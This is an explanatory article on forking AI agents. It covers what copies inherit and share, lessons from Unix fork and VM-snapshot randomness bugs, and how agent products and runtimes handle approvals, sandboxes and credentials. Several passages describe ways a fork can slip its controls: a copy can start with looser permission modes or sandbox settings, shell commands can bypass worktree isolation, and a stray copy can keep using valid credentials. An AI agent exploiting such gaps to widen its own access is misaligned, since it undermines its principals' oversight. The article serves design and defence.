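# What Forked AI Agents Inherit: Promises, Memories, Permissions and Responsibility

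## What happens when an AI agent is forked

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to decide what to do and then does it, for example by sending mail, editing files, calling other services, or sometimes paying for things. It may work for hours or weeks on behalf of a person or organization, called its principal. Forking an agent means copying it while it is running. The two agents start with the same history and then proceed separately. People also call the copy a "fork" and the agent as it was before the split the "parent".

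An agent can fork to try several things at once. If it sees two ways to repair a program, it can split, try both, and keep whichever works. Wang and Zheng (2026) build operating-system support for this in *Fork, Explore, Commit*. Their system keeps the changes from the first copy to commit and invalidates its siblings. Forking can also help with training. *BunshinRL* (2026) describes a way to fork an agent's whole workspace, including running programs, so that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can make many attempts from the same point. Copies like these mostly don't last long, and it matters little which one is "really" the original.

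Forking is harder to handle when the copies survive and the parent had dealings with the outside world. Copying a purchasing agent doesn't copy the firm's bank balance or the supplier waiting for payment.

### What an agent consists of

An agent's model uses its weights, a very large set of numbers, to turn a text into a continuation. Training sets the weights before the agent starts work, and running the agent does not ordinarily change them. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) calls the bare model a "stateless inference engine", which takes a prompt, returns a response and retains nothing from either.

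Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that developers who call the company's Claude models from their own programs send the full conversation with every request. (A beta feature lets the server hold the conversation between requests, but the server deletes it within an hour of its last use.) A developer can therefore fork an agent without copying any weights. Sending the same conversation twice, with a different next message each time, creates two agents that run on one model.

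A model's context is the text it is given at a particular moment, including instructions, conversation and tool results. The session is the saved conversation, which has its own identifier and can hold more than the context does. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which the session is a log that the system can only add to. A separate program, the harness, selects or summarizes the parts of the log that go into the model's context, and passes the model's requests on to its tools. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent runtime from Amazon that works in much the same way. Forking an agent in that runtime takes the log up to some point and computes the new agent's context from it. A forked agent can therefore inherit a record of things that neither it nor its parent currently has in context.

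The setup has several other parts besides the conversation. Stored memory is whatever the agent has written down for later sessions, such as a customer's preferences or a lesson from a failed order. Tools are the actions the harness offers, such as searching the web or placing an order. Credentials are secrets or signed tokens that a service accepts as proof of who is asking or what they may do. The remaining parts are the files the agent works on and the records other parties hold about it, such as the supplier's order book, the bank's ledger, or a message in somebody's inbox.

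### What a fork copies, and what stays single

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when an operator restores an agent to a saved state, and the model also applies to forks. Restoring the agent returns the parts covered by the saved state, K, to their saved condition. The agent's other parts may keep their current state or restart from another source. The outside world, W, includes remote services, payment systems, mailboxes and the lasting effects of the agent's past actions. Restoring the agent leaves W as it is now, even if K covers every internal part of the agent. Similarly, forking an agent duplicates everything in K, but both copies share the same W.

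What belongs to K depends on how the developers built the agent and how they copy it. Typical arrangements look like this:

| Part | Where it sits | After a fork |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model provider's servers | One set, which both forks use |
| Context and session log | Inside the agent | Two copies, identical up to the fork |
| Stored memory | Files or a database beside the agent | Two copies, or one store that both write to |
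| Tools | Descriptions inside, services outside | Two lists of tools, one service behind each |
| Credentials | The agent's own environment, or a vault outside it | Two copies of one token, or two agents drawing on one vault |
| Working files | A folder or an isolated machine | Two folders, or one that both edit |
| Other parties' records | Outside | One, unchanged |

Whether a fork copies an agent's credentials depends on where they are stored. If a token is among the agent's files, the fork copies it too. Anthropic's hosted service keeps tokens in a vault that the sandbox (the closed-off environment where the agent's code runs) can't reach, and a proxy fetches them when a session needs one. A copy of that sandbox would contain no secrets from the vault, but somebody would still have to decide whether the new session may use the proxy.

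Foster gives a more general reason why copying an agent doesn't settle what the copy may do. His working definition of an agent has four components: a goal, memory, an interface to the environment, and a "policy generator" that turns goals and observations into courses of action. He deliberately leaves out authority because he takes it to be a relation between the agent and its principal. An agent may be able to spend money, for example, without having permission to. If he is right, the principal has to decide what even a perfect internal copy may do.

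Promises similarly belong partly to the agent's state and partly outside it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state from one session to the next, counts open task commitments among the things an agent carries forward. It classes payments made and messages sent separately, as consequences linked to the agent's state but not part of it. The survey also suggests that the awkward cases have had little attention. Of the 435 works it coded, 269 dealt with retrieving stored state, but only 72 dealt with authority and 27 had any mechanism for rolling back what an agent had done.

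### Resuming, restoring, delegating

Several operations look like forking, and some use the same mechanisms. The simplest is resuming, in which the operator reopens a saved session and adds to it, so there is still only one history. Anthropic's *Work with sessions* contrasts this with forking, which starts a new session with a copy of the original's history and leaves the original unchanged.

Restoring a snapshot returns an agent to a saved state. If the operator restores it once and the later version is gone, there is still one agent, though it has no record of what it did since the snapshot, and the outside world has changed in the meantime. But an operator can often use a snapshot more than once. Wu and colleagues describe a cloud service, E2B, in which the original machine keeps running after the snapshot and the same snapshot can start several new ones. Restoring a snapshot twice, or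 once while the original is still running, uses the same technique but creates a fork, because more than one agent is then running.

Moving an agent to another machine can accidentally fork it if the old host isn't locked out. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) treats an agent's identity record, memory and software "body" as its lasting core, and the model, harness and host as replaceable. Its protocol for moving the core requires the old host to stay locked out once the new one is active, even if the old one reconnects.

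A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work. Unlike a fork, it usually gets a fresh context with only the instructions for its task. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an ordinary subagent in Anthropic's coding agent runs under its parent's credentials but does not receive the parent's conversation. So it can have its parent's access to the mailbox without any record of what the parent promised anyone. A fork has that record, whether or not it has the access.

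Zhao and Zhao also distinguish replication from forking. They define replication as starting the same saved state twice at the same time, and reserve "fork" for setting up a new agent with its own identity, private state and separate governance. Other developers use "fork" for both, arguably with good reason, since there is no visible difference at the moment of copying.

A copy ends up as either a second instance of the old agent or a new agent, depending on what its operator decides after the fork.

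Forks also differ in how much they copy. The most limited kind copies only the conversation. Copying the files preserves more but loses whatever the running programs held in memory. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) contrasts file copying with systems that clone a virtual machine by writing its entire memory to disk and reading it back, and with newer work that forks the live environment directly. *BunshinRL*, an example of live forking, briefly freezes the source, records its processes and open files, and rebuilds them in an isolated container, sharing unchanged memory between the two. The source then resumes. The rebuilt programs keep their process numbers, so those numbers can't be used to tell which side is the copy. An agent's identifier may not help either. Zhao and Zhao point out that if somebody copies an agent's directory to two servers, both copies carry the same identifier.

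### Two successors and one original

Philosophers call this situation fission. In the standard case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* sets out, surgeons transplant the two halves of your brain into two empty heads. Two people wake up, Lefty and Righty, each with your memories and character. If only one half had survived, many philosophers would say that the person who woke up was you. Lefty and Righty have equal claims to be you, but they can't both be you, because they are two different people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* distinguishes qualitative identity, which is exact similarity, from numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing. Suppose a parent agent P is forked into A and B. At the instant of copying, A and B can both be exactly similar to P. But if both were numerically identical with P, they would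 be identical with each other, and they aren't. Identity is "a one-one relation", as Parfit (1971) put it in *Personal Identity*, so P can't be identical with both of its forks.

### The purchasing agent P

Suppose an AI agent, P, buys supplies for a small firm. The firm gave it a budget of 100 units, and it has spent 40. It has also promised to pay a supplier 30 on delivery of goods that haven't arrived yet. It holds an access token for the firm's mailbox. At 11 a.m. it sent a customer's file to the wrong address, and nobody has noticed. At noon the firm forks P into A and B, and both keep working.

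Suppose also that the fork copied P's log and its token. A's and B's logs now each show 60 units left. If each agent spent that amount, total spending, including the 40 units already spent, would reach 160 against a budget of 100. If the firm's bank enforces the limit instead, the agents share a single balance of 60, and B could spend it all before A spends any. Both logs also contain the promise to the supplier, who has one order on the books and expects 30 units, not 60. Both agents can open the mailbox, and the token alone doesn't identify which one is using it. Both logs contain the misdirected message too, probably recorded as an ordinary successful delivery. A stranger has the file, and nothing the firm does to P, A or B can affect that copy.

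The firm has to settle permissions quickly, because A and B can spend money within seconds. It must decide how much each may spend, and whether both should keep access to the mailbox, only one should, or neither should until someone approves it again.

Once the goods arrive, somebody has to pay the 30. The supplier may get paid twice if both forks treat the promise as theirs, and it gets nothing if each leaves the payment to the other. It is also unclear whom the supplier should turn to, since it made its deal with P and may not know about the fork.

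The two agents' memories start to diverge right after noon. A might learn that a product is out of stock while B, working from an older price list, agrees to buy it. If the firm later wants a single purchasing agent again, it will have to decide which of their records that agent should have and what to do where they conflict.

The remaining question is who is responsible for the error with the customer's file. There was one agent at eleven, but by the time anyone notices the error there are two, and each has a log that records it sending the message. The error could count against A, B, both, or only the firm that ran them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, opens with a larger version of this problem, in which an imagined Claude model starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network. Anyone deciding which agent is at fault in that case must first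 decide whether there is one agent or seventeen.

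## What a copied process inherits: lessons from Unix fork

Programmers have been copying running programs since the early days of Unix, around 1970, and they have already run into many of the problems that can arise when an agent forks. A process is a running program together with its memory, open files and network connections. On Unix and similar systems, such as Linux and macOS, a process copies itself by calling a function named fork. The caller is the parent and the copy is the child. The parent keeps its process number and continues running, so it is always clear which of the two is the original.

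### One call, two returns

Suppose process 500 calls fork. The kernel, the core of the operating system, creates process 501 and gives it a copy of 500's memory, including the record of which instruction comes next. Both processes then continue from the same point in the same program. According to The Open Group's *fork*, the current text of the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, the call returns the child's number, 501, to the parent and 0 to the child. The program normally tests this value straight away so that the two processes run different code. If the kernel can't make the copy, the call returns -1 and there is still only one process.

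The return value of fork matters because the parent's and child's memories are otherwise the same. The child can get its own process ID from the kernel, but that is of little use unless the program saved the parent's ID before the fork. If the programmer forgets to test the return value, both processes do the same work.

Often the child soon calls another function, exec, which replaces its program and memory with those of a different program. For example, to run a command that a user types, the shell forks. The child redirects its input and output as the user asked, then calls exec to run the requested program. Exec discards nearly everything that fork copied into memory, which fixes several of the bugs described below.

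### Copied, shared and dropped

The POSIX text calls the child an exact copy of the parent and then gives a long list of exceptions. The main items sort like this:

| After the fork | State |
|---|---|
| Copied | Private memory, including variables, unsent output and the state of any locks; the list of open files |
| Shared | The open files and connections behind that list, with their read positions; memory that the program has marked as shared |
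| Dropped or reset | Process number; every thread except the one that called fork; pending signals; timers; record locks; counters of processor time |

Open files appear in two rows because a process refers to each one by a small number, its descriptor, while the kernel keeps the record of the file and the current read position. Fork copies the descriptors but not the kernel's records, which the parent and child share. If the parent has read 100 bytes of a file and the child reads the next 50, the parent's next read starts at byte 150.

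Some of the resets protect things that only make sense if one process has them. A record lock gives a process exclusive use of part of a file, so a child doesn't inherit its parent's record locks. But Linux man-pages' *fork(2)* notes that a child does inherit locks made with a function called flock. Inheritance depends on what the lock is attached to, and flock locks belong to the kernel's record of the open file, which both processes share.

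Whether a child process should receive a signal, which is a short notice such as "stop", depends on when the signal was sent. A signal sent to a whole group of processes before the fork should reach only the parent, while one sent to the group after the fork should reach both parent and child.

### Output printed twice

Programs usually collect their output in a buffer in memory and send it on when the buffer fills or the program ends. If a program prints "order placed" to a file and forks while that line is still in the buffer, both processes have a copy of the line. Each sends its copy to the file when it ends, so "order placed" appears in the file twice.

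The program can avoid this by emptying the buffer before it forks. Baumann, Appavoo and colleagues (2019) point out in *A fork() in the road* that the kernel can't empty the buffer itself, because it has no record that this part of memory holds unsent output. Alternatively, the child can end by calling _exit, which skips the step that normally empties buffers. Calling exec also works, since it discards the buffer with the rest of the old memory.

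### A lock that nobody can release

Many processes run several threads, which are separate lines of execution in the same memory. To stop two threads from changing the same data at once, a thread locks the data before changing it and releases the lock afterwards. Suppose one thread has locked a list and is halfway through adding an item when another thread calls fork. The child gets copies of the list and the lock, but only the thread that called fork. The thread that should release the lock doesn't exist in the child, so the child will wait forever if it tries to use the list.

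Baumann and colleagues give the memory allocator as a common case, since almost any program may need more memory. The GNU C Library's *Creating a Process* indicates that its ordinary fork function now resets the allocator's lock, but a program's other libraries have their own locks. In the Python developers' discussion *Switching default multiprocessing context to "spawn" on POSIX as well*, one participant posted a short program in which a thread prints "hello" a thousand times while the main thread starts a child that does nothing. The program froze "pretty reliably" on Linux. Users may not know that their program has threads, because importing a library such as NumPy can start some in the background.

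Forcing the lock open in the child isn't enough, because the list may be half changed. POSIX offers "atfork handlers", functions that a program registers to run around every fork. One handler acquires all the locks just before the fork, so that no thread is in the middle of a change, and two others release them afterwards in the parent and the child. The POSIX Programmer's Manual's *pthread_atfork(3p)* calls this good in theory but impractical. Every library in the program would have to follow the same scheme for which code is responsible for which lock, and most of the functions that release locks aren't safe to call in the child.

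The standard also describes copying every thread, an option that was rejected because a thread reading from a connection would become two threads reading from the same connection. After a process with several threads forks, the child may safely call only a short list of functions until it calls exec.

### The same random numbers

A program's "random" numbers usually come from a generator that computes each number from a state stored in memory, then updates that state. Two processes that start with the same state will draw the same numbers. PyCoder's Weekly links to a demonstration with PyTorch, a machine-learning library that can load training data with several forked workers. Each worker inherited the state of NumPy's generator, so they all returned the same numbers. The fix is to reseed each worker's generator, giving it a new starting state that includes the worker's own number.

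In machine learning, this mistake makes the training data somewhat less varied, but in cryptography it can expose secrets. Böck (2014), in *CVE request*, asked for an official vulnerability number for a bug in LibreSSL, an encryption library whose first two portable releases could repeat random numbers after a fork on Linux. Someone replied sceptically in the same thread (*CVE request*, 2014) that the failure needed an unusual pattern of use and that forking without exec was already risky. That is a fair point about the bug's severity, but it relies on the library's users knowing about the danger.

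A library can reseed itself only if it notices the fork. Atfork handlers don't always run, because a program can ask the kernel for a copy without going through the usual function. Van Riel (2017), in *mm,fork*, therefore added an option to Linux called MADV_WIPEONFORK. A library marks a region of memory, and the kernel fills it with zeros in any child. The library can keep a nonzero value there and check it each time before generating random numbers. If it finds a zero, it is running in a new child and must reseed. MacCárthaigh (2017), in *WIPEONFORK in Linux 4.14*, pointed out that libraries can also use the option to avoid duplicating secret keys. Gutmann (2017), in *WIPEONFORK in Linux 4.14*, objected that the option works only on whole pages of memory, so programmers would have to rewrite their memory handling to benefit.

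### When the whole machine is the copy

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software on a real one. Starting a virtual machine twice from the same snapshot copies its kernel along with everything else. Ristenpart and Yilek (2010) showed in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* that such copying could break encrypted web connections.

Researchers opened a browser in a virtual machine, took a snapshot, and then visited two sites, restarting from the snapshot before each visit. In all three trials, Firefox sent both sites the same secret, which is used to derive the keys for each connection. This happened on both Windows and Linux, unless the user had moved the mouse enough to add fresh randomness. Either site could then have worked out the keys for the other's connection.

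Servers were at risk of something worse. The web server Apache could sign messages with a scheme called DSA, which needs a new secret number k for every signature. If x is the server's private key and h is a number computed from the message, the signature consists of r, which depends on k, and

s = (h + xr) / k,

with all arithmetic modulo a public number. If the server signs two different messages with the same k, r is the same in both signatures, and anyone who sees them can calculate

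k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂) and then x = (s₁k − h₁) / r.

With x, an attacker can impersonate the server.

Apache added the time, the process number and part of its working memory to its random number generator before each request. But after a restart from a snapshot, the process number and the memory were the same as before, and the time could be too. Ristenpart and Yilek started the virtual machine five times from one snapshot and compared the runs in pairs. Under VirtualBox, all ten pairs contained signatures made with the same randomness, even with clock synchronization on, because the machine answered requests before it corrected its clock. Under VMware with synchronization, none or three of the ten pairs did, depending on whether they restarted the physical computer between runs.

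Getting fresh randomness from the kernel may not help either. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) reports cases in which Linux's generator produced exactly the same bits each time a machine resumed from a snapshot. Wiping memory on fork has the same limitation, because the copied kernel receives no signal that it was copied. The developers of BoringSSL, an encryption library that uses the wiping option, noted that the software running the virtual machines would have to signal the kernel inside to wipe the marked pages.

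Ristenpart and Yilek suggest drawing randomness from hardware or another source outside the machine. They also propose hedging, which limits the damage when that fails. The program runs the random number and the message together through a scrambling function and uses the result in place of the random number. Two different messages then get different values of k even if the generator repeats a number, and the private key stays safe.

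An operator who starts several agents from one machine snapshot inherits this problem directly, whatever the agents' models do.

### A connection left open

Suppose a program is connected to a supplier's server and forks a child to run a helper program. The child's list of open files includes that connection. When the parent closes its copy, the connection stays open because the child still has one, and the server may go on waiting for more data. The helper could also send messages over the connection without logging in.

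Open files survive exec by design, so that the shell can send a program's output to a file. To prevent this, the programmer has to mark a descriptor "close-on-exec", and the kernel then closes it when the child changes programs. The 2024 edition of POSIX adds a "close-on-fork" mark for descriptors that a child should never receive.

Both marks are exceptions to the default of passing everything on. Baumann and colleagues object that this default violates the principle of least privilege, under which a program should get only the access it needs. Some software depends on the default, though. Logan (2025), in *Prefer multiprocessing 'fork' start method if available*, patched the Python package capturer to use fork because capturer works by sharing open files with its child processes.

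### Should anyone still use fork?

Baumann and colleagues want operating systems to abandon fork. They describe it as a shortcut that suited the small computers of the 1970s; the first Unix version took 27 lines of code. By their count, POSIX had come to list 25 special cases in how a parent's state reaches its child, and anyone who adds a feature has to decide what a fork does to it. They also found that starting a new program with fork followed by exec took longer as the parent grew, while posix_spawn, a function that starts a program directly, took about half a millisecond regardless of the parent's size.

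Defenders of fork usually say it's simple to use. It takes no arguments, whereas the equivalent Windows function takes ten and many optional flags. A programmer who wants an unusual child process can fork, then adjust the child with ordinary commands before calling exec. Baumann and colleagues accept that this suits a shell, and that posix_spawn can't yet do everything that fork and exec can. In the comments on *Microsoft Research* (2019), the Linux news site LWN's notice of their paper, one reader argued for keeping both, with a direct function for simple cases and fork for hard ones. Another observed that forking and then cleaning up is easy for the programmer but constrains the kernel, while functions like posix_spawn are harder for the programmer but constrain the kernel less.

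Practice has since moved some way towards the critics' position. According to Python's *multiprocessing* documentation, Python stopped using fork by default to start worker processes on macOS in version 3.8, and on Linux and other POSIX systems in version 3.14. The default on Linux is now a "forkserver", a small separate process, normally with a single thread, that Python starts early and forks whenever the program needs a worker. Python therefore still uses fork, but the process it copies has very little in it. As a result, programmers have to package the data each worker needs and send it over, and some kinds of data can't be packaged.

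### What carries over to agents

Each of the four bugs has a plausible counterpart in the purchasing agent P. If P had drafted an order just before noon and not yet sent it, A and B might both send it, and a payment could likewise go out twice. If P was waiting for a subagent to return price quotes, the quotes might reach only A, while B's log would contain a request that nobody was going to answer. If P had already picked a reference number for its next order, A and B could use it for two different orders, and the supplier might discard one as a duplicate. The fourth counterpart is P's mailbox token, which corresponds to the open connection.

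It's therefore risky to copy everything by default and rely on somebody to remove what the new agent shouldn't have. The virtual machine cases also show that a copy can't establish that it is unique using only what it was copied with, so something outside A and B has to give them separate names, as the kernel does with process numbers.

Forked agents differ from forked Unix processes in how they use what they inherit. A Unix child process follows a path the programmer wrote before the fork, selected by fork's return value, and doesn't interpret its history. An agent's model infers what to do next from its log. B's log records a promise to pay the supplier 30, and unless somebody adds a note, it doesn't mention A. B may well conclude that it is the firm's only purchasing agent and that the payment is its job.

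Wiping is also harder. A programmer knows which page of memory holds the random generator, but P's promise might appear in an email, a to-do list and a summary of the morning's work, and deleting one would leave the others. Starting B with an empty context, as exec would, would remove the promise but also the history that was the reason for forking.

The firm can also tell B in plain words that it is a copy and that A will pay the supplier, which wouldn't work on an ordinary process. This is less dependable than a return value, because a Unix child that gets 0 takes the path written for 0, while B's model has to weigh one sentence against a long log that implies the opposite. The sentence may also be lost when the harness next summarizes the conversation.

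## What today's agent software copies, shares and drops

Developers of agent software must decide what a copy should get from its source, as the designers of Unix did. Their choices differ between products, and sometimes within one product.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can copy a conversation in several ways. Anthropic's *Manage sessions* describes `/branch`, a command that copies the conversation so far and switches the running program to the copy. The original stays on disk until the user returns to it, so only one of the two is active. Adding the option `--fork-session` when reopening a saved session starts a new process with a copy of the history. Anthropic's *agent view* describes `/fork`, a command that copies the conversation into a new background session while the original keeps running. P's fork at noon most resembles `/fork`.

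Moltis, an agent application that people use from a browser or from chat apps such as Telegram and Slack, has a `/fork` command. Moltis' *Session Branching* lists what the new session does and doesn't inherit. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has `thread/fork`, which copies a conversation's history into a new thread with its own ID. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the program controlling Codex can change the model, working folder and sandbox rules at the start of any turn, so a fork needn't keep the original thread's settings.

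The Agent Client Protocol lets programs such as code editors control agents from different developers. With a proposed standard method, `session/fork`, an editor could ask a copy of the agent for a summary without adding the request to the user's own conversation. The protocol's developers last revised the proposal on 16 November 2026 and still mark it as unstable.

| | Claude Code `/branch` | Claude Code `--fork-session` | Claude Code `/fork` | Moltis `/fork` | Agent Client Protocol proposal |
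|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | Copied | Copied | Copied | Copied, up to a chosen message | Copied, whole or up to a position the agent supports |
| Tools | Unchanged, same process | Some launch options needed again | No fork if the copy would lose a launch-time tool limit | Keeps the setting that turns external tool servers off | Tool servers named in the request |
| Permissions | Session approvals kept | Session approvals dropped | "Don't ask again" approvals and permission mode kept | Sandbox settings dropped | Not specified |
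| Files | Shared | Folder where the user launches it | Usually a separate working copy before code changes | Separate branch not inherited | Folder named in the request |
| Background work | Continues; output goes to the copy | Background commands not restored | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Identifier | New session ID | New session ID | New session ID | New session key, same agent ID | New session ID |

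### Approvals

Claude Code asks the user before it takes certain actions, and the user can choose "allow for this session" so that it doesn't ask about the same thing again. After `/branch`, those approvals still apply because the same process is running. After `--fork-session`, a new process starts without them, so the user has to approve the actions again. In both cases the agent has the same history, including the record of actions it took with permission.

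Anthropic has decided separately for each command whether approvals carry over. `/fork` also starts a separate process, but Anthropic lists the session's "don't ask again" approvals among the things it carries over, so approvals aren't simply tied to a process the way a Unix process's timers are. Some approvals also outlast the session. If the user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, Anthropic explains, it usually saves the rule in the project's settings, and every later session in that project picks it up. Even a fork that starts without session approvals has these saved rules.

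If approvals are dropped, a user with four forks may have to answer the same question four times, and will probably read it less carefully each time. A background fork that needs permission also stops until somebody opens it and answers. Keeping approvals avoids this, but the user may not realize that they now cover two agents. Suppose the firm had told P it could email suppliers without asking, which might have been sensible with one agent writing the emails. After the fork, A and B can both email the same supplier without anyone having considered whether they should.

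Dropping permission settings can also give the copy more freedom. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can read files and propose changes but can't make them. When a user resumes a planning session from the terminal, it normally stays in plan mode, but if the user adds `--fork-session`, the copy starts in whatever mode a new session would use. The agent can then make changes, though it may still have to ask before each one. Moltis doesn't copy sandbox settings either, so a fork of a tightly restricted session could be less restricted if the defaults are looser.

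It therefore seems safer for a fork to drop approvals by default and keep restrictions. If the software can't keep a restriction, it can refuse to fork. Claude Code's `/fork` does this if the user started the session with a limited list of tools that the copy wouldn't inherit. Similarly, the Agent Client Protocol proposal requires an agent to return an error, rather than copy the whole conversation, if an editor asks to fork at a position in the conversation that the agent doesn't support.

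### Subagents that inherit the conversation

Claude Code also has forked subagents. A user can start one with the command `/subtask`, and by default the model can start one itself. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a forked subagent gets its parent's full history, instructions, model and exact set of tools. It works in the background, and only its final result returns to the parent's conversation. An ordinary subagent starts fresh and gets only a filtered set of tools, which excludes, for instance, the tool that asks the user questions.

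Agent software copies the tools exactly partly to save money. A model provider can reuse its earlier processing when a new request begins with the same text as a previous one, and that text includes the tool descriptions. A forked subagent therefore costs less than a fresh one that needs the same background. Removing a tool from the copy's list would presumably lose some of that saving, so developers have a financial reason not to limit what a copy can do.

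They can get around this by leaving the tool in the list and blocking its use. Claude Code already does this in one case. A forked subagent can't start further forks, and at the maximum nesting depth it still has the tool for starting other subagents, but calling it returns an error.

Approvals can also pass from a forked subagent to its parent. When a background subagent needs permission, the question appears in the main session with the subagent's name. If the user gives an answer that lasts for the session, Claude Code applies it to the main conversation too, even if the user meant to trust only the subagent. However, Anthropic specifies that no agent's message counts as the user's approval, so A couldn't unlock an action for B by writing that the firm had agreed to it.

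Returning only the final result keeps the parent's context short, but the parent can miss things that matter later. If a forked subagent of P promised a supplier a quick payment and left this out of its result, the promise would be recorded in the subagent's own saved log but not in P's conversation.

### Files and unfinished work

Copying a conversation doesn't copy the files the agent has been working on. Anthropic warns developers that a forked agent's edits change the real files and are visible to any other session working in the same folder. Suppose A corrects a price in the firm's order sheet. B's log still contains the old sheet it read before noon, and if B writes a new version from that, it will erase A's correction.

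The usual remedy in programming is a git worktree, a second working folder with its own files and branch that shares the project's history. Claude Code normally instructs a copy made with `/fork` to create one before it changes any code. Outside a git repository, the copy usually edits the original files unless the user has set up another way to keep its work separate. A purchasing agent's spreadsheets may well be in an ordinary folder, so P's forks could lack this protection.

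Worktrees don't fully isolate a session either. Claude Code blocks an isolated session from directly editing the main folder or running commands there. But Anthropic notes that these checks don't track which files a shell command writes, so a copy command could still overwrite something in the main folder. A new worktree also leaves out files that Git has been told to ignore, where programmers often keep passwords, unless the user has listed them for copying. If A and B each have their own order sheet, somebody will have to reconcile the two.

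When a user resumes the same Claude Code session in two terminals without forking it, Claude Code mixes the messages from both terminals in a single log.

The results of unfinished work can also go to only one of the copies. After `/branch`, background commands and subagents keep running, but their output goes to the new branch. If the user later returns to the original, its log contains a request with no answer, like P's missing price quotes in the Unix comparison. When a user reopens a saved session, Claude Code doesn't rerun a tool that was interrupted, since the tool may already have had an effect.

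After a fork, Moltis leaves the link to a Telegram or Slack chat with the original session, so a customer's reply there doesn't reach both copies. Both sessions have the same agent ID, so telling them apart requires the session key or Moltis's record of each fork's parent and the point where it split off.

### L3M: a separate grant for the copy

L3M, the Amazon runtime that Eisenach and colleagues describe, stores an agent's permissions separately from the material that a fork copies. The fork receives the log and a copy of the source's "persona", which includes its role instructions, personality and lasting memories, plus any small programs the source has written for itself. The fork's permissions, called its grant, can't be wider than the source's, and the agent can't edit them.

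When an agent starts, the runtime reads the grant and creates an internal token for each power in it. The runtime offers the model only the tools those tokens cover, and checks the token's limits again on each call. If B's grant has no network access, B has no web tool, even if P's log is full of web searches. The log might still lead B's model to try searching, but the attempt would fail.

Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved that when an agent starts a child, the child's grant never exceeds its parent's. If the parent asks for a larger grant for the child, the runtime refuses the request instead of trimming it. The bound over a whole family of agents has exceptions, because each child also gets access to its parent's own branches and a person can widen a grant later. None of the theorems they list is specifically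 about forks.

"No wider" still allows the firm to give both A and B everything P had. A narrower grant also can't remove information. If B loses access to the mailbox, it still has every email in P's log.

The experiments tested how well L3M agents work under tight limits and did not test forking. Eisenach and colleagues ran 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark for agents, three times each. With a shell and no review of its commands, L3M scored 41.7%, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. With only tools whose effects the runtime could undo or limit in advance, it scored 27.0%. Claude Code, using the same model with its permission checks off, scored 59.5%, but L3M's developers had not yet tuned L3M for performance.

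In another test, a second model reviewed each shell command. This made no clear difference to the score but increased model calls by about 85%. Only 2.4% of the reviewed commands led to a disagreement that a person would have to settle. This kind of review could let a fork start without its source's approvals and still rarely ask the user, if the reviewing model's judgment is good enough.

### Copying memory without copying authority

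Zhao and Zhao argue that "copying memory does not copy authority". Identical memories can't determine which copy is entitled to continue, so someone with authority over the agent has to choose.

Their software, Enoch, enforces the choice by giving the new installation a higher number than the old one each time an agent moves. Before certain actions, a process has to show that its number is current. This stops an outdated copy only if its actions go through software that checks the number. Slack doesn't check it, so a stray copy with a working Slack password could keep posting until somebody revoked the password. Zhao and Zhao also think that an agent that moves to a machine with more powerful tools should need new authorization to use them.

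The tests covered moving an agent, not running two copies of it. In one, an established agent moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, then switched from Codex to Claude Code and from Slack to Telegram. Its identity record, memory and 22 old task IDs survived. Another test consisted of five supervised round trips between Codex and another runtime, Muse, with a small arithmetic task to finish on the way. All five succeeded at the first attempt, as did five comparison runs without a move, and the old installations would not run after each move. In a separate trial, a process was killed while it was waiting for a reply. The task still finished, and only once, and the software rejected a late reply to the abandoned request.

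Zhao and Zhao didn't test a stray copy with its own working credentials, and they leave open how several authorized copies should share work or combine their memories. Enoch's rule would suit a firm that wanted B to replace A. If the firm wants both to keep buying, it would have to set up at least one as a new agent with its own identity and permissions, or write its own rules for sharing work and combining memories.

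## Issuing credentials to forks and subagents

After the fork at noon, A and B share P's mailbox token, so the mail service can't tell which of them read or sent a message. If B misbehaves and the firm cancels the token, A loses access too. The *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, calls this impersonation and compares it with telling a friend your secret code for a night club. Nobody can tell which of you went in, and you can only shut your friend out by changing the code. In delegation, by contrast, the owner can revoke each permission separately and trace each use to whoever made it.

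To delegate to B, the firm needs to do roughly the following:

1. Identify the new process. Give B its own name, and establish which running program has that name without relying on what B's model reports about itself.
2. Issue a fresh credential to that process.
3. Narrow the credential to what B's work requires, such as reading mail but not sending it.
4. Set an expiry time.
5. Record who authorized B, on whose behalf, and which agent B was a copy of.
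6. Plan revocation, so that somebody can cancel B's credential without affecting A's and knows how long that will take.

The firm then does the same for A and cancels P's old token. Until it cancels that token, both forks have a working copy and can use it instead of their narrower ones. Narrowing each fork's credential also doesn't limit their combined spending.

### Identifying a process from outside

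B's log contains P's name, and B's model may well answer "P" if asked which agent it is. Workload identity systems identify the running program instead of relying on the model's answer. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely used standard for this. It defines a workload as a piece of software with a particular configuration and a single purpose. Each workload has an ID, such as "purchasing/b" within the firm's domain, and proves it with a certificate or a signed token.

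SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains how SPIRE, a program that implements the standard, assigns IDs. The firm first registers a rule, for example that a process running under the user account "agent-b" gets the ID purchasing/b. When B's process requests its credential, a SPIRE helper on the same machine gets the process number from the kernel and uses it to look up properties such as the user account and file path. The helper compares these with the registered rules and returns the matching credential, so the process doesn't need a password. The machine must prove its own identity beforehand, for instance with a document from the cloud provider.

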